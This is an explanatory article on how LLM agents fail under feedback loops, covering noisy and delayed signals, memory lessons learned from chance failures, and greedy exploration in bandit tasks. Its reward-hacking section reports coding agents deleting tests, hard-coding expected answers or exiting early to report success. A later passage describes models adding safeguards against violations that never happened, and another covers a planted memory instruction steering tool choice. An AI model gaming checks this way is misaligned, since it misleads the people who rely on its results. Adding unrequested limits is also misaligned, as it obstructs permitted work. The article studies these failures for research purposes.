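# How feedback-driven AI agents fail: noisy, adversarial and incomplete feedback, oscillation, and overfitting to short-term signals

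## How an agent uses feedback, and what can go wrong with the signal

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. The actions are usually tool calls, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. Each result gives the agent a signal that it uses to choose its next action, and this cycle is called a feedback loop. The loop lets the agent recover from mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the agent depend on the signal. If the signal is wrong, late or partial, or if the agent reacts to it too strongly, the agent can move away from its goal.

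### One repair, turn by turn

Anthropic's developer documentation includes a small example. A user asks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Tests are short programs that check whether other code gives the right results. On the first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the code and the tests. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it tells the user that the bug is fixed.

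In this example, the edit is the action, the test output is the signal, and the correction is whatever the agent changes because of the three failures. The loop also needs a stopping rule. Here the agent stops when the model writes a reply with no tool call, so the model judges when the work is done. Developers can also cap turns or spending, though a cap of two turns would have ended this run before the agent edited anything. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users, describes a stricter rule. The user sets a condition, such as a number of tests passed, and a second model checks it each time the agent tries to stop. The agent keeps working until it meets the condition or reaches its turn limit.

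The model itself does not change during such a run. In OpenAI's coding agent, the program that runs the model adds each tool's output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). When the prompt grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary, which can omit some of the earlier feedback.

Feedback of this kind helps. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) took the 32 programming problems that models had failed most often and gave four models the error messages and the details of the failed tests. All four solved more problems than they had in a single attempt, though DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

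### The inner loop and the outer loop

The repair of auth.ts is an inner loop, in which feedback changes the next action within one task. An outer loop changes something that lasts into later tasks, such as the prompt, a stored memory or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails a coding problem three times, notes that it keeps forgetting the case where the input list is empty, stores the note, and checks for empty lists on its next attempt. A bad lesson in the outer loop affects every later task in which the agent reads it, instead of spoiling just one task as a bad correction in the inner loop does.

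*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, makes much the same distinction between what it calls intra-task and inter-task feedback. Its standard example of intra-task feedback is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, a model with one or two worked examples in its prompt beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points. The experiments also showed an early loop failure, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes how much of the gain came from feedback, and attributes it instead to the close resemblance between the worked examples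 and the test tasks.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few months after ReAct and adds a step after each failed attempt. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a further model call writes a short account of what went wrong, which the agent reads on its next try. The memory usually holds only one to three of these notes. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, ReAct with reflection completed 130 within 12 rounds of trials, while ReAct alone stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to judge its own work and has no formal guarantee of success. Reflexion falls between the two loops because its notes outlive an attempt but the next attempt is often at the same task, and Liu and colleagues list it under both headings. ReAct and Reflexion remain in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home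 Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines them and stores at most three notes.

### Faulty signals and faulty responses

The first four rows below describe faults in the feedback signal that can mislead an agent, and the last two describe faults in how the agent responds to the signal.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy feedback | The signal varies by chance, so a good action can look bad and a bad one good | A correct repair fails its test because the network was slow that minute |
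| Incomplete feedback | The signal covers only part of what matters | The tests try only valid passwords, so code that accepts every password passes |
| Adversarial feedback | Someone has written or altered the signal in order to steer the agent | An attacker plants a line in an error log that blames a healthy component |
| Delayed feedback | The signal arrives after the agent has already acted again | A stock-ordering agent places a second order before the first delivery arrives |
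| Oscillation | The agent swings repeatedly from one error to the opposite error without settling | An agent that edits a prompt makes it too strict, then too lax, then too strict again |
| Overfitting | The agent adapts to accidents of the cases it has seen, so it does worse on new ones | After three late parcels in one town, an agent adds a permanent rule for that town |

Developers usually check for overfitting with held-out data, which are cases they keep out of the feedback loop and use only to test whether an improvement is real.

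Incomplete feedback also makes reward hacking possible. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines this as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. A coding agent can do it by deleting the tests, by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or by making the program exit early and report success. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns a reward, including these tricks. In an environment from which Gui had removed every copy of the answer, nearly every model tested searched for a ready-made solution, mostly on the hardest problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, because the figures depend heavily on what each test allowed the model to exploit.

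### How much of a success rate is chance

Noise is easy to underestimate when an agent has few results to go on. Suppose that a prompt succeeds on a fraction p of tasks, and that someone estimates p from n independent trials. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a prompt with a true success rate of 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, and the formula gives:

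| Trials | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(0.24 / 1) | 49 percentage points |
| 10 | √(0.24 / 10) | 15 percentage points |
| 100 | √(0.24 / 100) | 5 percentage points |

A single trial can only give a measured success rate of 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 60%, ten trials give five, six or seven successes about two-thirds of the time, and a less accurate result the rest of the time. Halving the typical error takes four times as many trials.

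Comparisons are harder still, and an outer loop consists largely of comparisons. If a second prompt succeeds 50% of the time and the agent tests both prompts on ten tasks each, the worse prompt scores higher about 25% of the time and ties another 16%. With 100 tasks each, it still scores higher about 7% of the time. An agent that runs dozens of these comparisons and always keeps the higher-scoring prompt will therefore keep some changes that were merely lucky. *MetaReflection* (2024), which presents a method for learning instructions from an agent's past attempts, reports as a limitation that small held-out checks made the results partly random and the learning unstable.

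The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Ten runs on the same bug provide a good deal of evidence about that bug but very little about other bugs.

### Correcting too strongly, and correcting late

A loop can fail even when every signal is accurate. Suppose that an agent is revising a draft that is 100 words too long, and that at each step it removes a fraction k of the error reported to it. This k is the correction strength, which control engineers call gain. If e(t) is the error after step t, then

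e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. When k = 1, the agent removes the whole error in one step. When k is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. When k is between 1 and 2, the agent overshoots every time, so the draft alternates between too long and too short, but each miss is smaller than the last. At k = 2 the swings stay the same size, and above 2 they grow.

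Now let each report arrive one step late, so that the agent corrects the current draft by the error of the previous one:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t − 1)

Whether this settles depends on the solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a constant z. Substituting gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and each has size √k, so the error oscillates and the size of its swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The swings die away only if k is below 1.

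When k = 1.5, the two loops soon behave differently. The agent in the delayed loop changes nothing at first because no report has reached it yet.

| Step | Error with no delay (words) | Error with a one-step delay (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −200 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −125 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 175 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 362.5 |

With the same accurate word counts, the agent nearly reaches its target in the column without delay, but ends up more than three times as far off as it began in the column with delay. Even k = 1, which is perfect without delay, makes the error cycle endlessly through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0. How strongly an agent should correct therefore depends on how old its information is. With this delay, k must be 1/4 or less for the loop to settle without overshooting.

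### Where the comparison with control engineering stops

Control engineers have proved many theorems about loops like these, and some researchers have begun to describe agents in the same vocabulary. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats the model as the machine under control and the correction prompt as the control input, so overshoot means a correction that damages content that was right. This vocabulary is useful, but a language model has no fixed k.

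In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count, while a checking program reported every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions allowed, average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test on ten models, they held the draft fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B could remove more words than requested when told to cut, but add fewer than requested when told to expand. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every tested request between removing 10 words and adding 20. Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to the exact correction in both directions. How strongly a model corrects an error therefore depends on the model and on the error's direction and size.

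These results also count against the claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that an agent's response to anomalies does not improve when the model does. Jiang and colleagues kept the form of the loop and the quality of the feedback constant, and the models still differed greatly. The paper is right, however, to stress that the program around the model supplies the feedback path.

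Some loops settle roughly as the simple equation predicts. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of research papers. Most of the edits came in the first few rounds, and their average size then decayed exponentially, as it would for a k between 0 and 1. But this loop had no outside target. The text settled into a form the model tends to produce, which may not be a better abstract.

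A further obstacle is that identical prompts can yield different outputs, as Du and Chan (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems. Even a carefully measured k therefore describes only a distribution. In their account, the analogy still partly holds, because the time a model takes to answer acts as a delay. They also describe what a stability guarantee would need. If the conventional part of the system tolerates disturbances and the model's errors stay within a known probabilistic bound, the whole system stays near its target, at a distance that grows with the size of those errors and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". The second condition is hard to meet because a model can be confident and wrong, so its output probabilities do not reveal its true error rate. Du and Chan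 know of no current method that supplies the bound in general, and they found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do prove theorems, by assuming such bounds. Their central idea is a stability budget. Let γ be the rate at which the error would die away if the agent left its controller alone. Without the terms for an agent that also redesigns the controller, their condition is

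γ > Lρ + βτ + ln(ν) / T

Here ρ limits how fast the agent adapts, τ is the longest total delay, and T is the average time between switches of strategy. L, β and ν express how sensitive the system is to each of these. Fast adaptation, long delays and frequent switching all reduce the same stability margin, so an agent with slow tools should change its strategy less often. The theory was close to the results of a small simulation with known constants. With neither adaptation nor delay, the theoretical minimum was 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. Nobody has those constants for a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the assumptions may be difficult to check for one. They also set the ambiguity of language to zero. A designer can use their result to decide in which direction to adjust an agent, but not by how much.

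Du and Chan propose that the model set goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability handles moment-to-moment control. An agent that rewrites a prompt, a memory file or a program usually has no such controller beneath it, so only measurement can show whether its loop settles.

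## Chance failures written into memory as lessons

A noisy signal can do lasting damage in the outer loop because the agent may save its reaction to memory. Suppose an agent uses the more reliable of two tools, the tool happens to fail, and the agent writes itself a note to use the other one next time. The original choice was right, and the failure provided almost no new information about the tool. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether current models write such notes and act on them.

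### How ReasoningBank writes lessons

The models in this experiment wrote their lessons under instructions from ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory system for agents. In this system, a model first reads the record of a finished task, called a trajectory, and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. After a success, the model must consider why the attempt worked and what would carry over to similar tasks. After a failure, it must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then write down how to prevent such failures. Each attempt yields at most three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. Before a new task, the system looks up the most similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's prompt.

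The evidence that lessons from failures help is thin. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding lessons from failures therefore gained only six of the 187 tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank three times on the same tasks with GPT-5-mini, and their best and worst runs also differed by six tasks. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents that had failed to fix real Python bugs received either a transcript of the failed attempt or a written lesson from it. It was unclear from the data whether either one raised the success rate of a retry.

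Ouyang and colleagues did test the effect of wrong labels. Their judging model was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time, so they simulated judges of different accuracy. The agent's success rate changed little as the judges' accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. Nakayashiki studied correct labels on outcomes that were a matter of luck.

### The two-tool experiment

Nakayashiki generated 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records or rebuilding a search index. Each task has two interchangeable tools that cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log gives each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. For each task, the experiment then goes through three steps:

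1. A script produces the record of a previous run. In it, an agent reads the log and calls either the better or the worse tool, and the script assigns a success or a temporary error. This gives four versions of each task.
2. The model under test reads the record and writes a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instruction for that outcome.
3. A fresh session of the same model receives the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then names the tool it would call first in a new scheduled run. Nothing is executed.

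In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240, so a single failure should matter little.

| | Better tool | Worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the log | 202/240 = 84.2% | 145/240 = 60.4% |
| After one more failure of the better tool | 202/241 = 83.8% | 145/240 = 60.4% |

The failure lowers the estimate by less than half a percentage point, while the gap between the tools is almost 24 points. The better tool would have to fail 95 times in a row for its overall success rate to fall below the other's. It fails about once in six runs, so the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is 82%. An agent that switches tools after such a failure raises its risk of failing on the next run from 16% to 40%.

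This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. The log included this assumption alongside the counts for half of the tasks, and only the counts for the rest.

### Isolating the effect of the lesson

A session might avoid the better tool just because it has read that the tool failed in the previous run. To separate that reaction from the effect of the lesson, Nakayashiki gave some sessions an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, a true fact about the same kind of work in the same format. Both groups had the same log and the same report of the previous run, so for a given outcome of that run, only the memory item differed.

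The main measure also compares the two outcomes. Let Y be the share of sessions that choose the worse tool when the previous run used the better one. Then

interaction = (Y[failure, lesson] − Y[success, lesson]) − (Y[failure, note] − Y[success, note])

This is how strongly the outcome affects sessions with a lesson, minus how strongly it affects sessions with an irrelevant note. The subtraction removes any direct reaction to the reported result, along with any general tendency to pick the worse tool. With the average rates of the 11 models, it gives

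(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points

or +0.112. An ideal decision-maker who knew where the lesson came from would score zero, because the lesson contains no observation beyond the log and the reported result. The sessions knew only that their memory items came from earlier runs, so they could have mistaken the lesson for additional experience.

Nakayashiki fixed the tasks, prompts and analysis plan and registered them publicly before the main run. That run took place on October 9, 2026 and produced 90,084 valid answers.

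### Bad luck changed later choices

After the better tool failed by chance, sessions that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for sessions that read the irrelevant note and for those that read a lesson the same model had written after the same tool succeeded. The 95% interval for the interaction is +0.097 to +0.126, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

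It took both the lesson and the reported failure to change which tool sessions chose. When sessions read the same failure lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. No session received a memory item that only repeated that the tool had failed, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

The effect varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions used to calculate the interaction. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had small positive estimates, +0.047 and +0.031, which did not pass the study's stricter test for an effect. The other six models met the registered criteria for carrying chance into the next decision. Their interactions ranged from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max, with DeepSeek V4 Pro (+0.277),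 Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 in between. These results by model were exploratory, and each model read only its own lessons, so a low score could reflect either better-written lessons or more careful reading of them.

Some of the lessons show how the mistake can arise. In one backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the alternative tool "in the same run" after an error. That is reasonable advice in the middle of a failed run, but the fresh session cited it at the start of a new run and called the worse tool first. After a chance failure in a shipping task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a lesson that described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool with the better record. Nakayashiki did not count how often lessons took either form. Whether a lesson names the worse tool is a poor guide to its effect, since 67% of Opus 5.5's failure lessons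 named it and none of Grok 4.7's did.

Resistance to planted instructions did not protect a model either. Some sessions included a planted memory item that told the model to use the worse tool first on every run. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, yet both were among the six models that followed their own misleading lessons. A developer who tested memory only with planted orders would have judged these two models safe.

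### Good luck had almost no effect

In the mirror-image test, the scripted agent called the worse tool and succeeded by chance. Across sessions, agents chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The interaction was only +0.002 (interval −0.001 to +0.005). DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the note.

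The failure instruction may partly explain the asymmetry, because it presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, but a different experiment makes it plausible. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the logs of a simple board game and let them add safeguards to the program around the player. Every move was legal. In 15 of 60 runs where the logs contained a harmless pattern resembling a familiar game rule, the models added a safeguard against a violation that had never occurred. For single proposals, this happened only when the instruction presupposed failures, not when it was worded neutrally. However, one model produced 11 of the 15 cases, and the error returned even with neutral wording in a loop that only added safeguards.

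There are other possible explanations. After a lucky success, the log still showed that the worse tool was worse, so the agent had a strong reason to ignore any praise of it. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for its choice only when it picked the better tool.

Without such a log, a lesson drawn from a flawed success can make later tasks fail. *Hippo* (2026), which presents another memory system, describes a task on GitLab, a site for hosting code. The task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the accepted answer was that there were none. The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer. Its lesson advised answering "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, but gave no verified way to check. Agents retrieved the lesson on three related tasks for which suitable repositories did exist, answered "N/A", and failed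 all eight attempts at each task. In a later version, the lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all eight attempts at each task succeeded. The developers had both excluded lucky successes and hidden the accepted answer from the model writing the lesson, so it is unclear from the comparison which change mattered.

### Outcome bias in people

Psychologists call the human version of this error outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform heart surgery. The students knew that the operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the decision an average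 of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both cases.

The finding has held up in larger samples. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) put the same case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count rated successful decisions higher. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the question with a stated risk of either 8% or 2%, and the average ratings were 1.66 and 0.88.

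The models' mistake is closer to one that Aiyer and colleagues mention from research on basketball, where coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it revealed little about the strategy. The comparison with people is imperfect, because the surgery experiments measured judgements of a past decision, whereas Nakayashiki measured the next choice. News of a failure alone also had almost no effect on the models' choices, since in sessions with an irrelevant note they nearly always kept the better tool. They made the mistake when they had first interpreted the failure in writing.

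### Could the failure be real evidence?

A tool that failed on its last run may still be broken, so switching can be sensible. Baron and Hershey use playing cards to illustrate when an outcome is informative. Someone who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns about the deck from each card, while someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing new about it. A log of 240 independent runs is close to the second case, so one more failure adds little information about the tool. If the log doesn't show whether failures are independent, the tool may have changed between runs, and its latest failure could be informative.

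The results partly support this objection. The interaction was +0.181 for tasks whose logs lacked the statement of independence and +0.042 for those whose logs included it. Most of the effect therefore came from tasks where switching was debatable, and only the smaller figure measures clear errors. Nakayashiki treats the split as descriptive, because it compares different sets of tasks.

After one failure in the sample task, switching to the worse tool improves the chance of success only if more than about 28% of the better tool's failures come from a fault still present at the next run. If f is that share, the better tool's chance of success next time is roughly (1 − f) × 84.2%, compared with 60.4% for the worse tool. The prompt gave the sessions reason to expect a smaller share, since it described both tools as operational that day and the log as stable for months. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026)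 simulates unreliable tools in which lasting outages make up about one in seven of the faults that return an error. That share was chosen for the simulation rather than measured, and an operator whose tools often stay down should switch sooner.

The objection also cannot explain the lesson's effect. Agents given the irrelevant note read about the same failure and had the same incomplete logs. If the failure had been good evidence of a fault, they should have switched too, but they did so less than 1% of the time, even on the tasks without the statement of independence.

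### Two changes to the instructions

Nakayashiki tested two remedies that change how the model writes the lesson. One adds a short note to ReasoningBank's instructions, telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand and to recommend a different action only if it was not. Baron and Hershey similarly suggested that people reanalyse a bad outcome from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. The other uses the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and tells the model to say so if nothing needs to change.

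The table gives the share of sessions that chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instruction | With decision-quality note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
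| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Under the registered standard, a remedy counted as reducing harm only if it lowered both the interaction and the gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failure, with the 95% interval for each change entirely below zero. Both remedies met this standard on the average of the 11 models, but neither met it for all six models that had carried chance outcomes forward. The decision-quality note met it for three of the six (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and the neutral instruction met it for all except Mistral Large 4. A developer therefore has to test a remedy on the model that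 will use it.

The neutral instruction has the better average, but it both stops treating failures separately and permits the model to recommend no change, so the study cannot show which difference helped. The study also did not include a tool that had really broken. An agent that learns to discount single outcomes might keep calling such a tool, and models also sometimes respond too little to losses in simple choice tasks.

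*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) instead recommends storing failed runs with their source evidence, so that an agent can check the basis of a lesson before reusing it. This may help agents that would otherwise see only the lesson, but only if they weigh the lesson against the evidence. In Nakayashiki's experiment, every session already had the full log in its prompt, and several models still followed the lesson.

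### How far the result extends

In each session, the agent read one lesson once and chose between two tools in an invented task. The experiment does not show how often real agents face such choices. It also omits retrieval and the build-up of many lessons, where early errors may accumulate or later experience may correct them. Ye and colleagues found some evidence of problems in longer runs. When they shuffled the order of the tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 percentage points on WebArena became a loss of 4.5 points.

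Nakayashiki adapted ReasoningBank's instructions from web browsing to operational tasks and allowed the lessons to name tools, which may have made it easier for a lesson to influence a later choice. But the test was lenient in giving every session an accurate log of hundreds of runs to compare with the lesson, which many working agents lack. Nakayashiki did not test whether a lesson changes more decisions when the log is missing.

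## Settling on an option too early in simple choice tasks

In Nakayashiki's experiment, every session had a log of hundreds of past runs. Many agents have to collect such evidence themselves, one choice at a time, and an agent that calls one tool learns nothing about the tool it didn't call. If early bad luck leads the agent to avoid the better tool, it may never gather the results that would correct the mistake. Researchers study this problem with bandit tasks, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

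### Regret and greedy choice

In a bandit task, an agent chooses among the same options in every round. Each option gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know, and in the standard version the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the option that has done best so far).

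Regret measures what the agent loses by choosing worse options. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(t) is the average reward of the option chosen in round t, the regret over T rounds is

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(t)), summed over t = 1 to T

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%. Each choice of B then adds 0.1 to the regret, even when B succeeds.

A greedy agent always chooses the option with the highest observed average. Suppose it tries each option once, and A fails while B succeeds. A's observed success rate is then 0% and B's is 100%. B's rate will fall, but it can never reach zero because B has already succeeded once, so the agent never tries A again. A fails with probability 0.4 and B succeeds with probability 0.5, so this start has a 20% chance. In at least one run in five, therefore, the agent permanently settles on the worse option, and its regret grows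 by 0.1 every round. This is a suffix failure, in which the agent never chooses the best option again after some point. Average regret can hide such failures, because the runs in which a greedy agent settles on A have almost no regret.

### A bonus for options with few trials

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, prevents this by adding a bonus to each option's average. In each round, the agent chooses the option with the highest score:

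score = m + c·√(ln t / n)

Here m is the option's observed average, n is how many times the agent has tried it, t is the round number, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more and grows slowly while the agent tries other options.

The table continues the example with c = 1. After its first success, B alternates between failure and success, and A succeeds on its second trial.

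| Round | A's successes | A's score | B's successes | B's score | Greedy choice | UCB choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.05 = 1.05 | 1 of 1 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | B | B |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33 | B | B |
| 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.27 = 1.27 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 + 0.73 = 1.40 | B | B |
| 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 + 1.34 = 1.34 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | B | A |
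| 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 + 0.99 = 1.49 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20 | B | A |

In round 6, the bonus makes the agent try A again even though A has never succeeded. The bonus ensures that A gets enough trials for its average to be informative, but doesn't itself indicate which option is better.

The difference in regret between greedy choice and a method with a bonus grows with time. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, prove that for any number of options there are cases in which greedy choice has an expected regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. Assuming that rewards follow a linear model, they also prove an upper bound of order √T log T on the regret of a method with a bonus, so its average loss per round approaches zero.

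### Early commitment in language models

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models explore without such a rule. An agent had to pass each simple arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In every round, the prompt listed how often the agent had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, with a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. In many runs, the model settled on one peer within the first few rounds, so it chose the better peer almost every time or almost never.

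Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably here. Even with 25 trials of each, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, larger than the true gap of 10. Some wrong answers were therefore unavoidable, so the early commitment is better evidence of a fault than the final choice. Errors are harder to attribute to chance when the gap is wider. When peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still gave nearly all its questions to A in many runs.

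Bad luck may not be the only cause, because models also tend to favour the option named first. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 look for gold on planet X or planet Y, in 200 runs of 100 rounds for each condition. The models almost always began with X. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time and the output settings were least random, the models chose the same planet in at least 80 rounds in at least 90% of runs. After a round without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

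This rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards, since the two planets were equally good. In the other condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. At their best settings, the models collected 73 to 74 rewards per 100 rounds, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But the better planet was also the one they tended to try first. The experiment therefore shows that the models rarely switched, but not how many rewards they would lose if Y were better or if the planets' reward rates changed.

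An option's name can mislead an agent in the same way as its position. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave three options either helpful or misleading names. In the abstract version of the task, misleading names raised Qwen3-32B's normalised regret from 0.00 to 0.79 and OLMo-3.1-32B's from 0.04 to 0.79. With misleading names, both models had tried fewer than two of the three options on average by turn 9. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had tried nearly all three, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27.

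With more options, models leave more of them untested. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2 models of three sizes on 64 bandit tasks, each with ten options and 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40% of the options, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. Without it, all three tried about 25%. The models tried few new options after the tenth round.

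Schmied and colleagues distinguished this greediness from frequency bias, a cruder habit of copying the most common action in the prompt, by repeating one action up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead, so it copied much less but still didn't explore.

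They also asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every option's score and act on the result. It identified the highest-scoring option in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was correct, it chose that option only 21% of the time. It chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Correct reasoning in an agent's output is therefore weak evidence that the agent will act on it.

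### How over-reaction and rigidity can both occur

Earlier experiments found what looks like the opposite fault. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for a single round and then returned to it. Across four tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

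A difference in the feedback may help explain the contrast. Horowitz and Plonsky showed the agent the results of both options in each round, so after a loss it could see that the other choice would have been better. In the planet game, the agent saw only the result for the planet it had visited, so a failure on X gave it no information about Y. The models, prompts and payoffs also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the feedback caused the contrast.

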